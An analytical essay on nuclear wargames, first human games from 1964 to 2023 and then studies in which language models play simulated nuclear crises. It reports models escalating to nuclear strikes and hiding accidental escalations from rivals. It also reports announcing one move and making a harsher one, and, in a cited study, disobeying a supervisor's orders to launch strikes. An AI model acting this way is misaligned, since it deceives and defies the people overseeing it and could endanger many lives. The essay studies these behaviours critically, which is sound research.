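In an experimental game, researchers fix the rules, run the game many times and randomly assign players to versions that differ in a single feature. If players use nuclear weapons more often in one version than chance would explain, that feature is probably the cause. But a game simple enough to repeat hundreds of times leaves out much of what makes a real crisis confusing.

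### Rehearsing the bombing of North Vietnam

In late summer 1964, a few months before the United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam, senior American officials played a second game, SIGMA II-64. General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam, according to Kempster's *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985). The game was part of a study of whether bombing would convince Hanoi that the war was too damaging to continue. Robert Johnson, who later made the study public, said its participants had doubted this from the start (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

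According to the Hoover Institution, the SIGMA games projected that bombing would fail and that the United States would get stuck in a long, costly war with serious political consequences at home. The institution found little evidence that these warnings influenced policy. President Johnson escalated the war gradually anyway, and Saigon fell about a decade later.

The games were right about the most important question. The Hoover Institution also credits them with predicting the dates on which the United States would start bombing and land marines at Da Nang, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Those were American decisions, and the players included some of the president's most senior advisers, so predicting the dates required no insight into Hanoi.

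The director of a 1964 game wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb "any quantity of punishment" that South Vietnam's small forces could deliver by air and commando raids, according to War on the Rocks. This judgement did not cover the US Air Force. In a 1966 game, the American team and the umpires were still arguing about whether bombing could bring Hanoi to negotiate.

The organisers of the 1964 game already doubted that bombing would work, so it is also hard to know how much the game added to what they believed. The people playing North Vietnam were Americans who could only guess what its leaders would endure. Later writers are more likely to remember a game that predicted events correctly than one that did not. Still, a group of American officials had found a plausible way for Hanoi to withstand the bombing, and anyone planning the campaign should have had an answer to it.

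### Proud Prophet, 1983

Proud Prophet was a much larger game about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* reports that several hundred people took part. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the main American decisions through stand-ins. Schelling directed the control team.

The Defense Department has released a heavily redacted report on the game that omits the findings. The account of the fighting comes from Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and acted as Weinberger's stand-in, and the journalist William Langewiesche. In their account, the Soviet side used a biological weapon against Bonn and then invaded West Germany. When its troops began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded in kind, and both sides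 moved on to larger weapons and more distant targets. The game ended with a massive nuclear attack and half a billion deaths.

Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, gives the main account of its lessons. He recalls that Weinberger and Vessey abandoned several existing ideas, including early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. American planners had assumed that Moscow would accept a ceasefire after limited nuclear strikes, but the Soviet team did not accept one.

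War Room concludes that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. The evidence doesn't support this, because the Soviet team was also American and used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The game could show that two groups of Americans disagreed about whether Moscow would stop, but not which group was right. The disagreement was still useful for Weinberger to discover, because his war plan assumed that Moscow would stop.

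### Why officials held back

Other American games went very differently. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used the declassified records of games played by senior officials to study why they were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. He examined 26 games from 1958 to 1972. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports how many contained each kind of reason:

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it |
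|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| Little military usefulness | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

Some games appear in more than one row. The low count for ethics is evidence against the theory that a moral taboo restrains leaders, although officials may have felt one without mentioning it in a strategy meeting.

Ludvik thinks roughly a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions are debatable. In one 1972 game, for example, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting and also worried about escalation, but Pauly counted only the second reason. The scenario descriptions are also very short. One is little more than the words "Poland crisis". If the scenario involved Soviet troops putting down an uprising while NATO watched, as in Hungary in 1956, it is not surprising that nobody used a nuclear weapon.

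The results also depend on who is playing. Pauly found that officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. A researcher who recruits students because officials are too busy may therefore overestimate how readily a government would escalate. Players' expectations may matter too. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of RAND's games in the 1950s, suggests that people there thought about nuclear weapons differently depending on whether they saw nuclear war as possible, probable or almost inevitable.

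### Games repeated as experiments

Letchford and colleagues built SIGNAL as both a board game and an online game about three fictional countries, Orange, Green and Purple. Players can trade, form alliances, negotiate and attack each other. The online version records every action and message, so researchers don't have to rely on notes. Thousands of people have played it.

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) describes an experiment designed to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as precise low-yield ones, make nuclear use more likely. Supporters argue that a threat to use a smaller weapon is more believable and therefore deters better. Critics fear that commanders would be more tempted to use such a weapon. The paper presents the experiment as a way to bring data to a debate that had been entirely theoretical.

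The SIGNAL team compared 210 games in which players had only high-yield nuclear weapons with 216 in which they also had tailored ones. Nuclear use was slightly more common in the second group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The result was the same without the last round, when players might attack because nobody could retaliate afterward. But the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. If the true rates of nuclear use were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second, for example, the difference would be statistically significant less than one time in five.

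In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game about cyber attacks on the systems that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. The 580 players came from government, the armed forces, business and universities, and played in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which was in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear power, "Other State", over a border region. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up an uprising and claimed the region. In the second, it invaded Our State and prepared its nuclear forces.

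The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams had an "exploit", a secret way to stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons. Some had a "vulnerability", meaning that Other State could do the same to them. The remaining teams had both or neither.

| Team's briefing | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
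| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 9% did in the second. Teams with only a vulnerability, which meant they might lose control of their nuclear weapons, never used them first, and many of their players said that the vulnerability had made them more restrained. One common theory predicts instead that a government in this position will be tempted to use those weapons first. Some teams with a vulnerability planned to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the decision, which would increase the risk of an accidental war.

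The exploit made teams more aggressive. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans to disable or destroy Other State's nuclear forces, and all but four of those plans included a cyber attack on its nuclear command system. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. That is only partly convincing, because the briefing told teams that the exploit had "a high probability of success". The better evidence of overconfidence is that a little over 30% of the teams without the exploit wrote one into their plans, although nothing in the briefing suggested that it would work.

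Teams in this game responded to a written scenario rather than a live opponent. This made their decisions easy to compare, but the game cannot show how one side's move provokes the next, which is how the disaster in Proud Prophet developed. Wargames as Experiments: Strategy and Unintended Escalation (WESUE), a European project, focuses on the interaction between adversaries. Its coordinator, Jean-François Bélanger, defines a wargame as a chance to watch two adversaries make decisions in a conflict. CORDIS's *Could war-gaming help turn back the hands of the doomsday clock?* (2026) reports that he created several paper games about escalation in Europe, which became the basis for software.

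The University of Southern Denmark hosted the project. Bélanger explained that governments make most such decisions in private and leave little data, so he wanted to simulate the decisions in realistic scenarios. A game can make up for the missing data only to the extent that its players decide as real leaders would. Running it more times shows more clearly how the players behave but doesn't make them more representative of leaders.

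### Why a game's percentages are not forecasts

The 9% rate of nuclear use in the cyber game is an average over four groups, and the researchers decided how many teams to put in each. The rate would have been about 21% if every team had received only the exploit, and zero if none had received it. The 9% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that a government in a similar crisis would use nuclear weapons.

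A forecast of nuclear war would also need the probability that such a crisis occurs. If that probability were 1% over the next decade, and leaders behaved exactly as the players did, the chance of nuclear use in such a crisis over the decade would be 0.09%. The game provides no evidence about how likely a crisis is, because the designers put every team into one.

Some designers deliberately choose dangerous situations. A project on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan ran its game 15 times, and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) reports that three runs ended in general nuclear war. One of the project's two research questions, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2024), was what creates the greatest pressure to use nuclear weapons. Three in 15 is therefore not an estimate of how often a war over Taiwan would become nuclear. It is also a very imprecise measure of what players do in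 this game, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

Designers may also leave out what makes leaders hesitate. *Politically unthinkable* (2024) examines why people use nuclear weapons in scenarios when no government has done so since 1945, and proposes that designers include the political obstacles leaders have faced in real crises. The Taiwan games left out ethics and broader political considerations, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money, so their players had fewer reasons to stop than a president would.

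Imaginary stakes could also distort the results, but it is hard to say in which direction. Nobody dies when a player launches a missile, and Panda and Reddie mention anecdotal evidence that people in games overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. But an official playing in front of colleagues may be especially careful to look responsible. During the Cuban missile crisis, Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that it showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". His comment is good evidence that games can feel like a crisis, but players might still decide differently in a real one.

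Comparisons between versions of a game are more reliable than the percentage of teams that launch in any one version. If imaginary stakes make every team twice as likely to launch, teams with an exploit will still launch more often than teams without one. But the comparison can mislead if imaginary stakes affect the two groups differently. A real president might distrust an untested cyber weapon far more than players do when they have just read that it will probably work.

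### Finding what analysts miss

Schelling observed that an analyst, however thorough, cannot list the things that would never occur to him, which is a problem for anyone trying to work out a rival's responses in advance. Bracken argues in *The Second Nuclear Age* that games "show you things you hadn't thought about before", because each team is free to do what it thinks the real government would do. In 1950, for example, the CIA failed to imagine that China would send whole armies and call them volunteers, but someone playing China in a game might have thought of it.

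In the games that Bracken describes, an umpire rules out impossible actions, and one who shared the CIA's assumptions might also have rejected the idea of an army of volunteers. Players from the same country and profession may overlook the same possibilities. A game can therefore reveal a gap in a plan, but finding none is weak evidence that the plan is sound.

None of these games is known to have identified the point at which a real rival would escalate. SIGNAL and the cyber game used fictional countries, and Americans played the Soviet Union in Proud Prophet. SIGMA II-64 came closest, because North Vietnam later faced the bombing that the players had considered. The game correctly forecast that North Vietnam would endure the bombing, but that forecast did not identify a particular American move that would cause North Vietnam or China to widen the war.

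Wargames are better evidence about the government whose officials are playing than about the adversary they portray. The records Pauly studied show what senior Americans said about using nuclear weapons when they thought the discussion would stay secret. Soviet analysts would have learned more about the American threshold for nuclear use from those records than Americans could learn about Moscow from watching colleagues play the Soviet side.

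## Simulated crises played by language models

Wargames with people are slow to organise, and players who repeat a crisis remember how it went the first time. Researchers can instead have language models play the governments. A model can play the same crisis hundreds of times, take either side, and, before every move, write down a forecast of what its rival will do. Researchers can compare each forecast with what the rival did.

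In the first of two influential studies from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that all five models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that violent and nuclear actions were rare. The most escalatory model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that rewards answers people rate highly.

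In the second study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated US–China crisis to language models and national-security experts. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a cautious young president, while State Beta had 347 warheads, a much larger army and an unpredictable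 leader.

Each turn had three phases. Each model first assessed the situation, including how honest its rival had been. It then predicted the rival's next action. Finally, it announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both models chose at the same time. They could see each other's announcements and actions from the last five turns, and a record of major deceptions that went back further.

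The models chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. Payne gave each option a number for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions.

| Value | Moves | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture | 8 |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protests, sanctions and conventional war | 11 |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, demonstrations and threats | 4 |
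| 450 to 725 | Limited nuclear strikes | 3 |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of an all-out nuclear attack | 2 |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear attack | 1 |

The side that took the higher action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A lead of five points won the game outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. Payne also added accidents, so that whenever a model chose an action of 125 or above, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would raise it by one to three rungs, and only the side responsible would know. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider revealing their accidents, but none ever told its rival that a move had been unintended.

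| Model | Games reaching 450 or above | Games reaching 850 or above | Games reaching 1000 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. After 268 nuclear actions at 125 or above, the rival de-escalated 25% of the time. Payne takes this as evidence that nuclear threats seldom deter, but his scoring rules are at least partly responsible. A model that answered a nuclear threat with a milder action usually lost territory, and territory decided who won.

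### What the 95% figure counts

Accounts of the tournament use its most quoted figure, 95%, for two different results. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to signalling in the headline but later quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. The paper reports both results. Both sides made at least a nuclear signal in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached tactical nuclear use (450) in 20. The only game without tactical nuclear use was the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

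Payne's figure for tactical use counts every action from 450 upwards, including the two threats at 850 and 950. His appendix mentions three occasions when a state threatened an all-out attack before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three separate games and neither side used a nuclear weapon later in them, actual use would have occurred in 17 games, or 81%. Some of those uses may also have been accidents, since the program could turn a threat at 350 into a strike. Even so, at least one side used nuclear weapons in most games.

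The press release also describes tactical use as "less common" than signalling, which seems to contradict the 95%. The two differ because a game counts towards the 95% if either player reached 450, whereas individual models did so in 64% to 86% of their games.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether GPT-5.2 chose all-out nuclear war. Three games reached that level, scored as 1000, two through GPT-5.2's moves and one through Gemini's. Four of the paper's notes list GPT-5.2 as choosing 1000. According to the main text, however, it chose 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and accidents raised both to 1000.

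The main text is almost certainly right. In the second game, GPT-5.2 described its choice as tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". This fits the option at 725 but not the one at 1000, an attack on the capital and population centres. The accident rule could raise an action by up to three rungs, and 1000 is three rungs above 725. The notes probably list the action the program recorded after the accident. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Payne likewise counts a couple of all-out strikes by accident and one by choice.

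Gemini made that one deliberate choice on the fourth turn of a scenario called First Strike. Players were told that the rival was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. This is close to an extreme version of Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, so the result is weak evidence of what Gemini would do in a crisis where striking first brings no advantage.

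### How well the models predicted each other

The tournament produced about 650 forecasts of a rival's next action. Payne measured the average distance in points between the forecast and the action the rival took. In the table, a positive bias means that rivals tended to escalate more than the model had forecast.

| Model | Average error | Bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
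|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Payne's main text attributes the average errors to the open-ended games, but the appendix labels them as covering the whole tournament. The appendix's label fits the numbers better, because two players forecasting on each of 329 turns would produce 658 forecasts, while the nine open-ended games would produce only about 390.

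Payne calls the models generally accurate, but the scale makes this hard to judge. All 11 diplomatic and conventional moves lie within 97 points of each other, so a forecaster can confuse a formal protest with a major ground offensive and still have a smaller error than Claude's average. A forecast of a protest (3) even counts as within 50 points if the rival sends troops across the border (50). Comparing the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last move, would help, but the paper doesn't do this.

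The forecasts also differ from those a government needs when it worries that a strike might cross a threshold. Each model predicted its rival's next action before choosing its own, whereas the government needs to know how the strike would change its rival's response.

The models' announcements were a poor guide to their actions in the most dangerous moments. When Claude took an action below 200, it matched its announcement 84% of the time, but between 200 and 500 it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. A rival that trusted Claude because of its record in minor confrontations would therefore have misjudged it in a nuclear one. Payne thinks Claude built up trust in order to exploit it, and that its rivals failed to adapt even though they could see its recent record.

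### Deadlines and sudden escalation

The worst forecasts that Payne describes came in games with a deadline. In four of these games, Claude or Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would act much more mildly than it did.

| Scenario and turn | Forecast | GPT-5.2's choice | Result after any accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource race, turn 15 of 15 | Claude: major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear strike (450) | 450 |
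| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude: nuclear demonstration (250) | Threat against cities (850) | 850 |
| First Strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini: nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) | 1000 |
| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini: all-out conventional war (100) | Several nuclear strikes (725) | 1000 |

In the resource race, Claude based its forecast on GPT-5.2's "100% reliability over 5 turns", meaning that GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced on each of them. But the state that held more territory after turn 15 would win everything, and GPT-5.2 was behind. GPT-5.2 reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. Its restraint on earlier turns, when it still had a chance to recover, was weak evidence of what it would do on the last turn. American planners may have made a similar mistake about Iran in 2026.

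Gemini's forecast in the regime survival game shows that a model can recognise a danger without predicting it. GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini took this as a pattern of bluffing and expected another conventional attack. In the First Strike game, Gemini considered that such behaviour might be hiding preparations for an all-out strike, but still predicted only a threat.

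An average error can hide failures like these. A forecaster who is wrong by 20 points on each of 18 turns and by 625 on the nineteenth has an average error of about 52, which is lower than any of the three models achieved, even though the forecaster missed the only turn that mattered. The four cases are only examples, and the published percentages imply that almost 60 of the tournament's forecasts were at least 200 points too low.

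Payne attributes GPT-5.2's change in behaviour to the deadlines. The model reached 450 in only one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight of its games with a deadline. If the nine games that reached 450 had been spread at random among the 14, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. Something about the deadline games clearly mattered, but the deadline may not be the only cause, because Payne used different scenarios for the two groups. The First Strike instructions, for example, said that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and the regime survival instructions said that "all options must be considered".

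Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the content of the scenarios. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier First Strike rounds without an enforced deadline, which supports his explanation, but he gives no figures for those rounds. A better test would run each scenario with and without a deadline.

He suggests that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a tendency toward restraint that pressure could overcome, and that this tendency also explains why the model never chose 1000. He concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If he is right, a safety test in calm conditions could give a government false confidence about how a model would behave in a crisis.

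### Goals and menus

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar escalation but did not find it at first. Their game put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The models set their own aims and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the two states conducted nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and there was neither a war nor a demonstration. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game became nuclear.

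League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in a game rather than from the models' own dispositions. They ran each version only a few times, so the evidence is weak. Even if nuclear war occurred in 30% of such games, a run of three games would include no nuclear war about a third of the time. They also point out that their design, unlike Payne's, had no set goals and no menu, and that they don't know which difference mattered. Researchers could find out by running all four combinations, with or without goals and with or without a menu, many times each.

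Low escalation by a model that has been given no goal would not show that it is a safe adviser. Governments in a crisis have goals, and an official who asks a model for options will probably mention them. The third version of the game may therefore be more relevant to real use than the first two.

An earlier experiment shows that the same model can behave very differently in different settings. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models short dilemmas with three options: negotiate, match the rival's move, or escalate. He designed the options to have the same expected value. Negotiating brought a small certain benefit, while escalating brought a 25% chance of one four times as large. Across the three military and trade scenarios in English, the models escalated once in 720 decisions. One of the five, Claude Sonnet 4, threatened or carried out nuclear attacks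 in most of its games in the 2026 tournament.

The two studies differed in many ways, so no single feature explains the contrast. But in the 2025 study, escalating offered no higher expected value than negotiating, and each decision was independent of the others. In the tournament, the more aggressive side gained territory, and each move affected the next. A researcher who saw only one of the studies could reasonably have called Claude cautious or reckless, depending on which one it was.

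### Wording and settings

The 2025 study mainly tested whether models take more risks when a situation looks like a loss, as people often do. In the border dispute, the models matched the rival's move in 75% of decisions when the text emphasised their country's possible losses, and in 32% when it emphasised possible gains. The difference did not appear in the trade dispute or when Payne replaced the story with bare mathematics. The models' choices therefore depended on the scenario's language as well as on whether it emphasised gains or losses.

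Translating the border dispute into French also changed the models' answers. They escalated in 12 of 245 decisions in French (about 5 per cent), compared with none of 240 in English. The rate in French is still low, but a government would not expect a rival's threshold for escalation to depend on which language the government's own analysts used.

Elbaum and Panter tested ways to reduce escalation. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They also tried having the model write private notes before it acted, either about balancing its objectives against the risks or specifically about de-escalation. They ran each version ten times.

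| Version | Average escalation score | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Notes on balancing objectives and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The original version produced about six nuclear actions across its ten runs, and the version with notes on de-escalation produced none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, because users without technical training can control the problem with little effort. Their results support this for Mistral-7B, but they did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, and a model that always recommended surrender would also have a low escalation score.

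The findings are less encouraging for anyone who wants to forecast with such a game. If one extra instruction can cut escalation by more than half, the original score did not measure how a real country would behave. A user could also write instructions that raise the score.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested these influences on a much larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing the country making the decision and adding sentences to the text. They put each question to eight models five times and received about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force.

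The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers chose threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's tournament, where it reached 450 in every deadline game. A model's answer to a single question about a crisis is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do after 15 turns of losing territory.

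The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five attempts agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others, so an official who asked only once would not know that another attempt might have produced very different advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but not the most cautious, since it chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

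Changing the country that the models advised had a larger effect than changing the wording. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues caution that differences between countries are not necessarily bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

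The ranking of countries may not be stable across tests. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, on foreign policy more generally, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two benchmarks used different models and covered different kinds of action, so they do not directly contradict each other. But neither ranking should be used as a guide to which real government is most likely to fight.

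The researchers also checked whether the menu left out answers that models would have chosen. They repeated a sample of questions with the option "None of the above", and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the benchmark's subjects, the alternatives that models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Real governments do this too. The Cuban missile crisis ended through a mixture of threat and restraint, which a player cannot choose when the menu offers only a threat or no escalation.

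### Which models researchers tested

| Study | Models | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Payne's 2025 study | GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Pro | One choice from three options |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B | 14 days, 27 actions |
| Payne's tournament | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Up to 40 turns, 30 actions |
| Jensen and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B | One choice from two to five options |

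AI companies have since released more capable models, which none of these four studies covers. Payne expected newer versions to replace the three models he tested soon, and noted that they might behave differently. Jensen and colleagues also limit their findings to the versions they tested.

More capable models are not necessarily more restrained. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, and found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic actions. In some simulations, models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

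### Evidence about models or about leaders

Panda and Reddie argue that treating a game between language models as a wargame is a category error. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure, including professional habits and beliefs that players might never mention in an interview. Games played by language models instead provide data on the models, which they accept can help developers improve their systems. They also credit Payne with being more careful than the headlines about his work.

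They also offer a reason why models escalate. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and far less is about how to end a nuclear war after limited use or how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on rivals believing them. Officials usually express their doubts in private, where they are unlikely to become training text.

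A model trained mainly on public statements will contain more information about a state's declared red lines than about its actual thresholds, which is a serious problem for forecasting. Models gave 136 benchmark answers when "None of the above" was an option, and a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A model that threatens nuclear war on North Korea's behalf may likewise be repeating what North Korea says about itself. Fearon's argument implies that a rival learns little from such statements.

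Training text cannot fully explain escalation, though, because Claude Sonnet 4 almost never escalated in 2025 but did so repeatedly in 2026, with the same training. League and Dawson's results suggest that having a goal can lead a model to escalate. The two explanations are compatible, because a model might need a goal before it draws on what it has learned about coercion.

Payne responds to the broader objection by arguing that simulations can still be useful if researchers first calibrate them by establishing where models do and do not reason like people. Researchers could then have models play thousands of games, which would be far too expensive with human players, to test, for example, whether an alliance commitment deters an attack. He compares this with the work of Kahn and Schelling, who also studied nuclear crises without data from a nuclear war.

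So far, the evidence that the models are calibrated to human behavior is weak. Payne finds that Claude managed escalation much as a skilled human leader might and that GPT-5.2's optimism resembled human wishful thinking. But no people played his game, so he was comparing the models with general patterns in history and psychology. Lamparth's study compared models directly with people, and the models did not match the experts.

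Researchers could test models on the cyber game that Schneider and colleagues ran with human teams, in which only teams with a secret way to disable the rival's arsenal used nuclear weapons. They could give models the same briefings and see whether the models reproduced this pattern. They would need to compare the models with unpublished human results, since a model could have learned the published ones from its training text. A match would show only that models can imitate wargame players.

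The objection matters less when a government plans to use a language model as an adviser, because officials then need to study the model's own behaviour. League and Dawson want AI systems in wargames for this reason. They call for experiments with proper controls and enough runs to separate real effects from chance.

Panda and Reddie also see good uses for models in games with human players. A model could draft scenarios, help umpires decide whether an unusual move is plausible, sort through notes after a game, or suggest how an adversary might respond. Such suggestions could help with Schelling's problem that analysts cannot list what would never occur to them. If Arvia's staff asked a model for 50 ways Belmark might respond to the loss of its radar, some of the answers would probably surprise them. They would still need other evidence to judge which of the 50 Belmark's generals were likely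 to choose.

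## Models of what a forecast does to a crisis

A forecast of a rival's response, whether it comes from a spy, a statistical model or an AI system, can make war more or less likely. It can restrain a government that was about to gamble, or embolden one that was holding back. Formal models help to work out when each happens.

### Cautious and bold governments

In the tough-or-soft example, A can demand 60, which any B accepts, or 80, which only a soft B accepts. Demanding 80 is better for A when the probability that B is tough is below 0.5. If A now puts this probability at 0.6, it demands 60 and there is no war.

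Then A receives a forecast that identifies B's type correctly 80% of the time, whichever type B is. If the forecast is "soft", the probability that B is tough drops to about 27%, so A demands 80. Soft rivals accept this demand, but tough ones fight. Since 60% of rivals are tough and the forecast mislabels a fifth of them as soft, the chance of war rises from zero to 12%.

A has good reason to use the forecast, because it raises A's average result from 60 to 64. Soft rivals do worse, usually keeping 20 instead of the 40 they would have kept without the forecast. A perfect forecast would be even better for A and would bring the chance of war back to zero, since A would demand 80 only from rivals who would accept.

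The same forecast has the opposite effect if A initially believes there is a 0.4 probability that its rival is tough. Without the forecast, A demands 80 every time and the chance of war is 40%. If A has the forecast, it demands 60 whenever the forecast is "tough", so war occurs only when a tough rival is wrongly forecast to be soft, and the chance of war falls to 8%.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Chance of war if A starts at 0.6 | Chance of war if A starts at 0.4 |
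|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0% | 40% |
| 55% | 0% | 40% |
| 65% | 21% | 14% |
| 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A forecast that is right 55% of the time changes nothing, because A sensibly ignores it. For a cautious A, the most dangerous forecast is one just accurate enough to act on. The chance of war jumps from zero to about 24% as accuracy passes 60%, then falls only gradually as accuracy improves further. If cautious and bold governments were equally common, the 80% forecast would halve the overall rate of war, from 20% to 10%, but all the new wars would involve cautious governments that would have kept the peace without the forecast.

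These figures assume A knows how accurate the forecast is. Suppose A starts with a 0.6 probability that its rival is tough and believes the forecast is right 80% of the time, when it is right only 55% of the time. A demands 80 whenever the forecast is "soft", and the forecast wrongly labels 45% of tough rivals "soft", so the chance of war is 27%. A's average result is 59, below the 60 it could have had without a forecast.

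Overconfidence matters much more when war would be a catastrophe. Suppose war would cost A 970 instead of 10. Demanding 80 is then worthwhile only if the probability that B is tough is below 2%, and an A that initially puts that probability at 0.6 should ignore any forecast that is less than about 98.7% accurate. But if A's advisers claim 99% accuracy and the true figure is 90%, A will act on the forecast and face a 6% chance of war. On average, it will gain about 7 from successful demands and lose about 59 in wars.

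### When learning raises the risk
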